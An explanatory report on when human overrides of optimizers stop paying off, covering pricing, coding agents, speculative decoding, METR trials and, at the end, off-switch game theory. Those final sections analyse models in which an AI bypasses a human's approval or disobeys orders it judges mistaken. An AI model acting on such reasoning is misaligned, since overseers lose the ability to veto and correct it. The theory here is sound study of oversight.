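# How often humans can override an optimizer before it stops adding value

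## Optimizers, overrides and what counts as added value

Many organisations use software to search for the best available action but let a person override it. Shops do this when setting prices, self-driving car developers when testing cars with a safety driver, and programmers when using AI agents that write and run code. The person can stop a harmful decision but can also reject a good one, and checking takes attention either way. If people intervene often enough, the software is no longer worth having. A clothing retailer's clearance sales illustrate most of the terms needed to work out where that point lies.

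In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how the Spanish chain Zara marks down its stock at the end of each season. Every week a system forecasts demand, searches for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the whole sale, and recommends a price for each category of garment. A country manager then confirms or changes each price. The system is an optimizer, meaning that it searches for the action that scores best on some objective and then proposes or takes it. Each recommended price is a proposal, the manager is the reviewer, and changing the price is an override. The fallback is whatever happens after an override, which here is the manager's own price. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of proposals.

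In the winter 2010 sale, managers for countries where Zara owned the shops overrode the recommended price 39.0% of the time, while managers for franchise countries, using the same software, overrode it 53.6% of the time. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving alone. The two groups had different markets as well as different habits, so the gap doesn't show which group was overriding well.

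### Blocking, substituting and interrupting

Besides changing a price, a person can override an optimizer with a veto, which blocks an action without choosing another. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command, and the user can refuse. Nothing then happens, at least until the agent tries another route.

When a manager at Zara overrides a recommended price, the manager's price goes on the label instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) gives a simple model of this kind of override. The recommended price stands with probability *p*, which depends on the circumstances, and otherwise the human's preferred price applies. The person has delegated everything when *p* is 1, and the software has no influence when *p* is 0. The value of an override depends on how good the human's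 price is as well as how bad the recommendation was.

Interrupting is different again because the act has already begun, as when a safety driver takes the wheel or a programmer halts an agent halfway through a job. The fallback is the state the unfinished act leaves behind, such as a database with half its records moved, and that can be worse than either finishing or never starting. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the power to stop the system, and it requires that a stopped system halt "in a safe state".

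People also move between these forms as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Counting only refused permissions would make the experienced users appear to have stopped supervising.

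Retraining or redesigning the optimizer does not count as an override here. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system that produces them.

### Better than what?

How much value Zara's system adds depends on what it is compared with. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8% over the old manual process. This compares managers who had recommendations with managers who didn't, so it doesn't show whether revenue would have risen further if nobody had changed the recommended prices.

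Researchers therefore measure how well the person and the optimizer each perform alone and how well they perform together. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reserve the word synergy for a pair that is right more often than either the person or the algorithm alone. A pair that beats only the person achieves augmentation, a much easier standard. A firm can judge whether the optimizer is worth keeping by comparing the pair with the person alone, and whether the reviewer is worth keeping by comparing the pair with the optimizer alone.

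These comparisons give opposite results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, a person working with AI outperformed a person alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair averaged 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts much about a particular shop or hospital.

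There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though that is a correlation across studies. Overriding usually does not divide the work this way, because the reviewer and the optimizer both decide the same question.

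Risk assessment in courts shows why one comparison can't substitute for another. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Such a tool may predict well but no better than judges do. Even if it outperforms judges on its own, giving them its predictions may not improve their decisions, and its accuracy hardly matters if they routinely disregard it.

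The break-even override rate is the rate at which the optimizer, with human review, is worth no more than the fallback, which is what would happen without the optimizer. The reviewer's time counts against the optimizer in this comparison, and it can be considerable. At the start of the winter 2010 sale, for example, Zara's managers had hundreds of prices to set every week.

### One hundred proposals

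The override rate mixes two kinds of event, and separating them takes a table with four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. In its plainest version, where participants saw only the overall advice, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. For 100 proposals, rounded to whole numbers, that gives:

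| | Proposal stands | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Faulty proposals | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The fault rate, *m*, is the share of proposals that a fully informed overseer would not want carried out: 25 in 100. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer overrides, 11 of 25 or about 44%. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer overrides, 24 of 75 or about 32%. The override rate, *o*, is the total of the middle column of overrides, 35 in 100. As a formula:

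*o* = *m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f* = 0.25 × 0.438 + 0.75 × 0.322 ≈ 0.35

If the participants had accepted every proposal, 75 of the 100 cases would have come out right. With their overrides, 62 did (51 sound proposals accepted and 11 faulty ones caught). They rejected 24 sound proposals to catch those 11, which lowered the number of correct outcomes but could still be worthwhile if accepting a faulty proposal did more than about twice as much damage as rejecting a sound one.

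Another version of the experiment gave participants explanations, together with separate advice for each type of input. Overrides fell to about 26 in 100 and the share of cases that came out right rose to 66.9%, but the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Participants had become readier to agree with the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad. More cases came out right because participants agreed more often and most of the advice was good.

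The formula has three unknowns and only one observed number, the override rate, so that rate alone can't identify any of them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, overriding it in the remaining third of cases. At that same override rate, the pair is right in all cases if every override lands on a wrong recommendation, but in only 33.3% if every override lands on a correct one.

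Algorithm aversion is reviewers' tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than the available alternative, which raises the false override rate. Reviewers can also accept automated output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias that lowers the catch rate.

Filling in the four cells for a real deployment is hard. The experimenters knew which advice was wrong because they had the answers. A firm needs some independent check, such as later outcomes or a panel of experts, and it may not even have a count of overrides. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that recognising an override requires linking a human action to an earlier AI output, and that production systems often do not record this link. Accepted proposals are also hard to interpret. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell whether a manager who confirmed a price had been persuaded by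 it or already had that price in mind. Even when a manager is right to reject a bad price, the replacement can be worse.

### Why a person overrides

Sometimes the optimizer makes an error that people can correct by overriding it, without any inside knowledge. Pricing algorithms that track competitors once listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure put thousands of products on sale at £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000.

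In other cases the optimizer did well with the data it had, and the person knew something more. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula reasonably predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Judges may see remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, a study at a car-parts retailer, reports that firms let staff overrule their software on the same grounds, that managers might have private information the tool lacks. This problem needs a different remedy from an error, because better arithmetic won't help an optimizer that never receives the relevant fact.

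A third cause of overrides is that the optimizer pursues a different objective from the user's. Even if a risk score predicts reoffending perfectly, a judge may depart from it because the judge also weighs deterrence and retribution. In several retail studies that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite, users deviated because the algorithm left out some of their costs or incentives, and its designers improved it once they understood why. If the difference in objectives persists, it is misalignment, which overseers have to infer because an override alone doesn't show its cause.

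The person can also be wrong. Zara's managers earned more when revenue was higher, so their incentives nominally matched the system's goal of maximising revenue. But before the system arrived, managers had marked down items that looked likely to remain unsold at the end of the sale, and they kept doing so afterwards. Their weekly reports displayed unsold stock prominently, whereas revenue over the whole sale was a forecast. Judges make a similar mistake when they let a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue influence a decision.

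An error, a missing fact and a wrong objective all make a proposal faulty by the definition above, because a fully informed overseer would not want it carried out. Only the reviewer's own mistake produces a false override. All four cases look the same from outside, because an observer sees only that the manager changed the price.

Some interventions fit none of these. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code. In the largest group, 32% of the sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. But in 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own, and in 5%, they changed their requirements mid-task. Counting the last two groups as objections to the agent's work would overstate how often users disagreed with it.

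### Overrides per proposal, per mile and per session

The table of 100 depends on proposals being countable and roughly equal in size, and neither condition holds for long, even within one product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of the agent's requests for permission and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company suspects that many people approve permission requests by reflex, which is plausible. But a plan also combines many choices in one proposal, so even a perfectly attentive user would probably reject plans more often than single commands.

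The same session can have very different override rates, depending on the unit counted. Suppose an agent presents one plan and then asks to run 99 commands, and the user rejects only the plan. The override rate is 1% per proposal, 100% per plan, or one per session, and all three figures are correct.

Rates per session are also hard to compare because sessions vary in length and difficulty. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, the two figures suggest real improvement, but the fall in interventions alone could equally have come from shorter sessions.

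Self-driving cars steer and brake continuously rather than making separate proposals that can be counted, so regulators count miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, uses the agency's 2025 data to calculate one disengagement per 19,234 miles for Waymo, one per 60,682 for Zoox and one per 646 for Nuro. A mile of empty road involves far fewer decisions than a mile of city traffic, and a cautious driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Nor can anyone compare Waymo's figure with the 3% of permission requests that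 programmers refuse without knowing how many decisions a car makes in a mile.

Even an accurate count of proposals gives each one equal weight. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studied Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets prices by default. Human overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations but about 15% of revenue.

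## Calculating the break-even override rate

Calculating the break-even override rate requires assigning each outcome a value in money, hours or some other unit. The fallback has a value of zero, so a positive total means the optimizer is worth having and a negative total means people would do better without it. A proposal that goes ahead adds *g* if it is sound and subtracts *L* if it is faulty. Reviewing a proposal subtracts *c* whatever the reviewer decides, and each override subtracts a further *k*, for example for undoing work or starting again. An overridden proposal otherwise counts as zero, because the fallback takes its place.

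Out of all proposals, a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) are sound and go ahead, and a share *m*(1 − *d*) are faulty and go ahead. The average value per proposal is therefore:

*V* = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)*g* − *m*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* − *k* × *o*

Here *o* is the override rate, *m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*, as before.

The right figures for *g* and *k* depend on the fallback. Zara's managers would otherwise set each price themselves, so *g* is the extra revenue from a good recommendation plus the time it saves them. Choosing their own price doesn't count towards *k*, since they would have done that anyway. But if a programmer stops an agent that has moved half the records in a database, *k* includes repairing the database and could easily exceed *g*.

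### When every override is right

Suppose the reviewer catches every fault and never rejects a sound proposal, so that *d* is 1 and *f* is 0. No faulty proposal gets through, which removes *L* from the formula, and the override rate equals the fault rate. The value per proposal becomes (1 − *o*)*g* − *c* − *k* × *o*, which reaches zero when:

*o* = (*g* − *c*) / (*g* + *k*)

With *g* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 5, the break-even override rate is 9/15, or 60%, so the optimizer can be wrong more than half the time and still be worth having. If each review costs 6 instead of 1, the break-even rate falls to 4/15, or about 27%. If reviewing and overriding both cost nothing, an optimizer that is wrong 99% of the time is still worth keeping because the other 1% of its decisions add value.

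Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the break-even rate a lot. Suppose a reviewer catches half the faults and rejects a tenth of the sound proposals, and each missed fault costs 50. With the original costs (*c* = 1, *k* = 5), the optimizer stops adding value when about 21% of its proposals are faulty, at an override rate of only 18%. If each missed fault costs 100, the break-even override rate falls to 15%.

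The rate drops so far below 60% because missed faults do damage but are not counted as overrides. This reviewer would override only 50% of proposals even if every one were faulty, so an alarm set at the simple formula's 60% would never go off.

### When review is worth its cost

An optimizer can be worth having and its reviewer not. Without review, the average proposal is worth (1 − *m*)*g* − *m* × *L*. Subtracting this from *V* gives the condition for review to be an improvement:

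*m* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *m*) × *f* × *g* + *c* + *k* × *o*

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss from discarding sound proposals, plus the cost of reading everything and carrying out the overrides. If *c* and *k* are both zero, only the trade-off between faults caught and sound proposals lost remains, as in the earlier table of 100 proposals.

The same reviewer can meet or fail the condition. The first two rows below differ only in the cost of a fault, and 10% of proposals are faulty in both. The other rows show different ways to reach the same override rate. In every row, *g* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 5.

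| Reviewer | Fault rate | Cost of a fault (*L*) | Override rate | Value with review | Value without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the faults, rejects a tenth of sound proposals | 10% | 50 | 14% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| The same reviewer | 10% | 100 | 14% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 14% | 50 | 14% | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Rejects 14% of proposals at random | 10% | 50 | 14% | 1.7 | 4.0 |

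In the first row, overrides prevent losses of 2.5 per proposal, throw away gains of 0.9 and cost 0.7 to carry out, which leaves a net benefit of 0.9. Reading every proposal costs 1, so the firm would be better off by 0.1 per proposal if it let the optimizer run unchecked. When a fault costs 100, the same overrides have a net benefit of 3.4, well above the cost of reading.

With this reviewer and a fault rate of 10%, the best policy is to use the optimizer without review if a fault costs less than 52, with review if it costs between 52 and 128, and not at all if it costs more than 128. The override rate is 14% at every fault cost, so it isn't enough on its own to choose among the three policies.

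Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a simpler version of this calculation, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for factories checking incoming parts. Under Deming's rule, a factory inspects every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise, it inspects none. This is the condition above for an inspector who never errs and can reject parts at no cost. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, Deming's threshold is 2%. For the fallible reviewer in the first row, review is worthwhile only when the fault rate is above 10.4%, about five times as high.

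Both rules treat every fault as equally harmful. If reviewers catch large faults more often than small ones, the faults they miss are milder than average, and review is worth more than this calculation implies. It's worth less if the worst faults are the hardest to see.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, fits the perfect-reviewer formula almost exactly, and engineers can measure all the time and computation it uses. A language model normally needs a full run to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias sped this up by having a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead. The large model checks the whole draft in a single run, keeps the tokens before the first rejection, discards the rest and adds one token of its own. Its rejections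 are not strictly overrides, because the reviewer is a model rather than a human, but the same arithmetic applies.

The large model can accept a token even when it might have picked another. Suppose its probabilities for the next word are 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", while the draft model's are 80% and 20%. The algorithm keeps every drafted "dog" and three-quarters of the drafted "cats", and changes the remaining "cats" to "dog". This keeps 80% of drafted words, and the output is "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, exactly as if the large model had worked alone. Since quality cannot suffer, *L* drops out of the calculation, which then depends only on time.

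Let α be the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token, and let *n* be the number of tokens in each draft. The cost *c* is now the time for one run of the draft model divided by the time for one run of the large model. Each round takes *nc* + 1 times as long as a run of the large model and produces (1 − αⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − α) tokens on average. The speed-up is therefore:

(1 − αⁿ⁺¹) / ((1 − α)(*nc* + 1))

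This calculation assumes that every token has the same independent chance of acceptance and that checking a whole draft takes no longer than writing one token. With one drafted token per round, the speed-up is (1 + α)/(1 + *c*), so drafting saves time exactly when α exceeds *c*. Leviathan and colleagues prove that if a single drafted token doesn't help, a longer draft won't either.

The break-even formula gives the same condition. An accepted token saves one run of the large model, so *g* is 1, and a rejection adds no further time, so *k* is 0. The break-even rejection rate is then 1 − *c*. If the draft model takes a fiftieth of the large model's time, *c* is 0.02, and the draft model saves time as long as the large model rejects fewer than 98% of its tokens.

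Leviathan and colleagues tested several draft models with T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They measured the speed-ups in this table, except the one in the last row, which they calculated for a trivial draft model that picks the most likely next token from a lookup table.

| Draft model and task | Drafted tokens rejected | Relative cost (*c*) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, translation | 25% | 0.02 | 3.4× |
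| T5-large, translation | 18% | 0.11 | 1.7× |
| T5-small, summarising with random sampling | 47% | 0.02 | 2.3× |
| Lookup table, translation | 80% | about 0 | 1.25× |

T5-large had fewer of its tokens rejected than T5-small did on the same translation task, but it gave half the speed-up because each of its tokens took more than five times as long to draft. The formula correctly predicted a larger speed-up for T5-small (3.2) than for T5-large (2.5). It overestimated the speed-up for T5-large, partly because real tokens don't have equal and independent chances of acceptance.

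The result also depends on whether speed or computation matters more. With an acceptance rate of 80%, five tokens per draft, and drafting that takes negligible time and computation, the system generates text 3.69 times as fast, but the large model performs 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations because it also processes tokens it then discards. This benefits an operator with spare computing power but may hurt one without it.

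Speed-ups also vary with the model. For Vicuna-33B, a larger open model, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speed-ups of about 1.3 to 1.8 times with the original method and 2.1 to 2.8 times with a later one, EAGLE.

### METR's trials with programmers

The value of *c* for human reviewers isn't known in advance. The best-known attempt to measure whether AI saves programmers time, once they have checked and corrected its work, is a randomized trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed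 to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, so the override rate was more than 56%. The acceptance figure excludes three developers who used their own Cursor accounts.

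Several terms in the formula were unfavorable. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, which raises *c*. All of them reported having to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes, so they gained less from an accepted output than it seemed. Rejecting an output could also mean losing a lot of time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code himself.

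The trial doesn't prove that checking and rejecting AI code caused the slowdown. In recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If that share held across the trial, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. About 11 of those minutes were spent on reviewing and cleaning up, which leaves 108, still more than the original 100. Developers spent some of that remaining time writing prompts and waiting for answers. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown, including the AI's low reliability, the very large codebases, and the developers' extremely good knowledge of them. They expected AI to do better on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

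The developers were also free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, so in principle it should never have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused it because they overestimated its value. If so, people can go well past the break-even point without noticing, and asking them whether a tool is worth having won't reveal that they have.

These tools are now long out of date, and METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In an experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect.

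The real saving was probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks, presumably those on which AI would have saved the most time. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. So developers could tell to some extent where *g* was high, even though the first group had misjudged its average.

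In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR (2026) suspects that even the lower figures are too high, given how wrong the developers in its first trial were. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people who used one of two AI models to speed up a training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. This is good evidence that newer models help more, though it doesn't measure the gain over using no AI.

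Review still takes substantial effort, even with better models. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that much of the gain didn't increase the firms' software output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The formula treats *c* as constant, which is reasonable for one more proposal when reviewers aren't busy. When proposals arrive faster than people can check them, each review also delays the next, and *c* rises. The same problem limits how many self-driving vehicles one person can supervise.

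### When rejecting is cheap

Code autocompletion can stay useful with far more rejections than one might expect from these trials. Suggestions appear in grey text, and the programmer accepts one with a single key or rejects it by typing on. Rejecting a suggestion this way makes *k* almost zero, and *c* is small because there are only a line or two to read.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, calculated the break-even point in units of time. The lowest acceptance probability at which a suggestion is worth showing is the time a programmer spends waiting for it and checking it, divided by the time saved if it is accepted. The time saved is the time to write the code by hand minus the time to edit the suggestion. This ratio equals *c*/*g*, so the break-even override rate is 1 − *c*/*g*, the perfect-reviewer formula with *k* at zero. For example, if a suggestion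 takes 2 seconds to check and 4 to edit, and the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, the suggestion is worth showing when the programmer has at least a 12.5% chance of accepting it, so the break-even override rate is 87.5%.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers rejected 66% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. If the true rejection rate in METR's first trial was close to the minimum of 56%, Copilot's was at least as high. Yet in a GitHub experiment that Mozannar and colleagues cite, in which 95 people wrote a web server, Copilot may have cut the time in half. Writing a small program from scratch is much easier for an AI than changing existing code in a million-line codebase, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but a tool can clearly be useful even when people reject most of its suggestions.

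A rejection may also have little to do with the quality of the suggestion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the acceptance rate was 70% when programmers were checking a suggestion but only 20% when they were thinking about new code to write. Even a correct suggestion breaks their concentration if it arrives at the wrong moment. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), based on large-scale industrial data, also describes unwanted suggestions as disruptive, so *c* is slightly larger than the reading time. Medication alerts also take only a moment to dismiss, but wrongly dismissing one can harm a patient.

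Because of these interruptions, developers of autocompletion try to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject. Mozannar and colleagues used records of 168,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers. They calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected anyway.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained its autocompletion model to decide when to show a suggestion. In the paper's simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the break-even override rate is 75%. This threshold applies to each suggestion separately, so the average acceptance rate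 should be well above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the suggestions eliminated were ones they would have rejected.

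## What a human veto guarantees in theory

The break-even formula assumes that the optimizer submits every proposal and follows the reviewer's decision. But an optimizer may be able to act without asking, or may choose its proposals based on how the reviewer is likely to respond. Computer scientists and economists have modelled both cases. The most reassuring results concern an optimizer that has the same goal as its reviewer but is uncertain what that goal is.

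### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*. The robot knows only how likely each value is, and its sole aim is to do as well as possible for the human. It has three options:

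- It can act at once, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A robot that doesn't ask will act if the action's average value, E[*U*], is positive and switch itself off otherwise, so it gets max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of E[*U*] and zero. A rational human, meaning one who always picks the better outcome, stops the action whenever *U* is negative. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. Doing so can't lower the average or leave it below zero, so waiting is never worse than the best the robot can do alone. It is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

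For example, suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, so a robot that couldn't consult the human would switch itself off and get 0. If it waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. If the chance that the action is good rises to 95%, acting without waiting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the robot should wait even when it is confident.

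This game assigns no cost to asking. If each review had a cost, as in the break-even formula, asking would be worthwhile only if that cost were below 6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The human's decision must also depend on *U*, because a veto is useful to the robot for the information it carries. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of *U*, waiting would be worth half of E[*U*], which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher.

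### When the human makes mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of waiting for any beliefs the robot might have and any rate of human error. The calculation requires only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The result is the value formula from the previous section with the costs of reviewing and overriding set to zero.

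The table applies it to the two examples, with a human who makes the wrong decision one time in five.

| | 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best the robot can do alone | 0 | 8.5 |
| Waiting for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waiting for a human who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| That human's override rate | 44% | 23% |
| Error rate above which waiting stops paying | 43% | 9.5% |

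In the first example, the fallible human is still well worth asking. In the second, asking makes the outcome worse, because the human has many good actions to reject by mistake and few bad ones to catch. Of the 23 overrides in every 100 actions, 19 are wrong. The override rate is lower in the second example, so a firm that took a low rate as evidence of good oversight would wrongly conclude that oversight works better there.

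Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. More generally, they prove that a robot certain of *U* has no reason to defer to anyone who might err.

They also analysed a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

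σ² × *s* − |μ| × *q*

Here *q* is the chance that the human reverses what the robot would have done alone, and *s* measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The second term is what the robot would lose if these reversals were random. The first is what it gains because they aren't random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Making a robot very unsure of what people want can help keep it under control, but it also makes the robot less useful, because it stops making good use of what it already knows. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

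### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth, which few reviewers do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which type of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

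| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that shares the human's goals can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human.

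This objection is much weaker if the human and the assistant can communicate. If the assistant reported its type of code, the human could refuse only the two harmful combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a side that knows everything the other knows can make all the decisions without loss, and full communication can put either side in that position.

Smaller improvements in what the human knows can make the assistant defer less and leave both better off. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. An overseer who saw only the drop in deference might suspect misalignment, although the human and the assistant have identical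 goals by assumption.

### Obedience and autonomy

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. One possible source is the human's earlier orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which the human orders an action at every step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The human and the robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The robot estimates these weights from the orders.

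Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more value the robot produces, on average, than it would by following every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any advantage requires some disobedience.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits the evidence so far, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If the human sometimes errs, the robot can infer what the human wants from many orders and recognise the mistakes. In the long run, it follows an order only when no other action is better. It eventually gains more from disobeying a more error-prone human, but it also takes longer to learn, because each order is weaker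 evidence.

The proof assumes that the robot's model covers everything the human cares about. Suppose a self-driving car's model includes journey time and fuel but not carsickness, and a passenger keeps ordering it to take a slower, straighter road. No combination of weights on time and fuel can explain these orders, so the car treats them as mistakes and takes the winding road.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

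Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether a model fitted to each order alone would produce the same action. With the estimation method they recommend, the actions should nearly always match if the model is good. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

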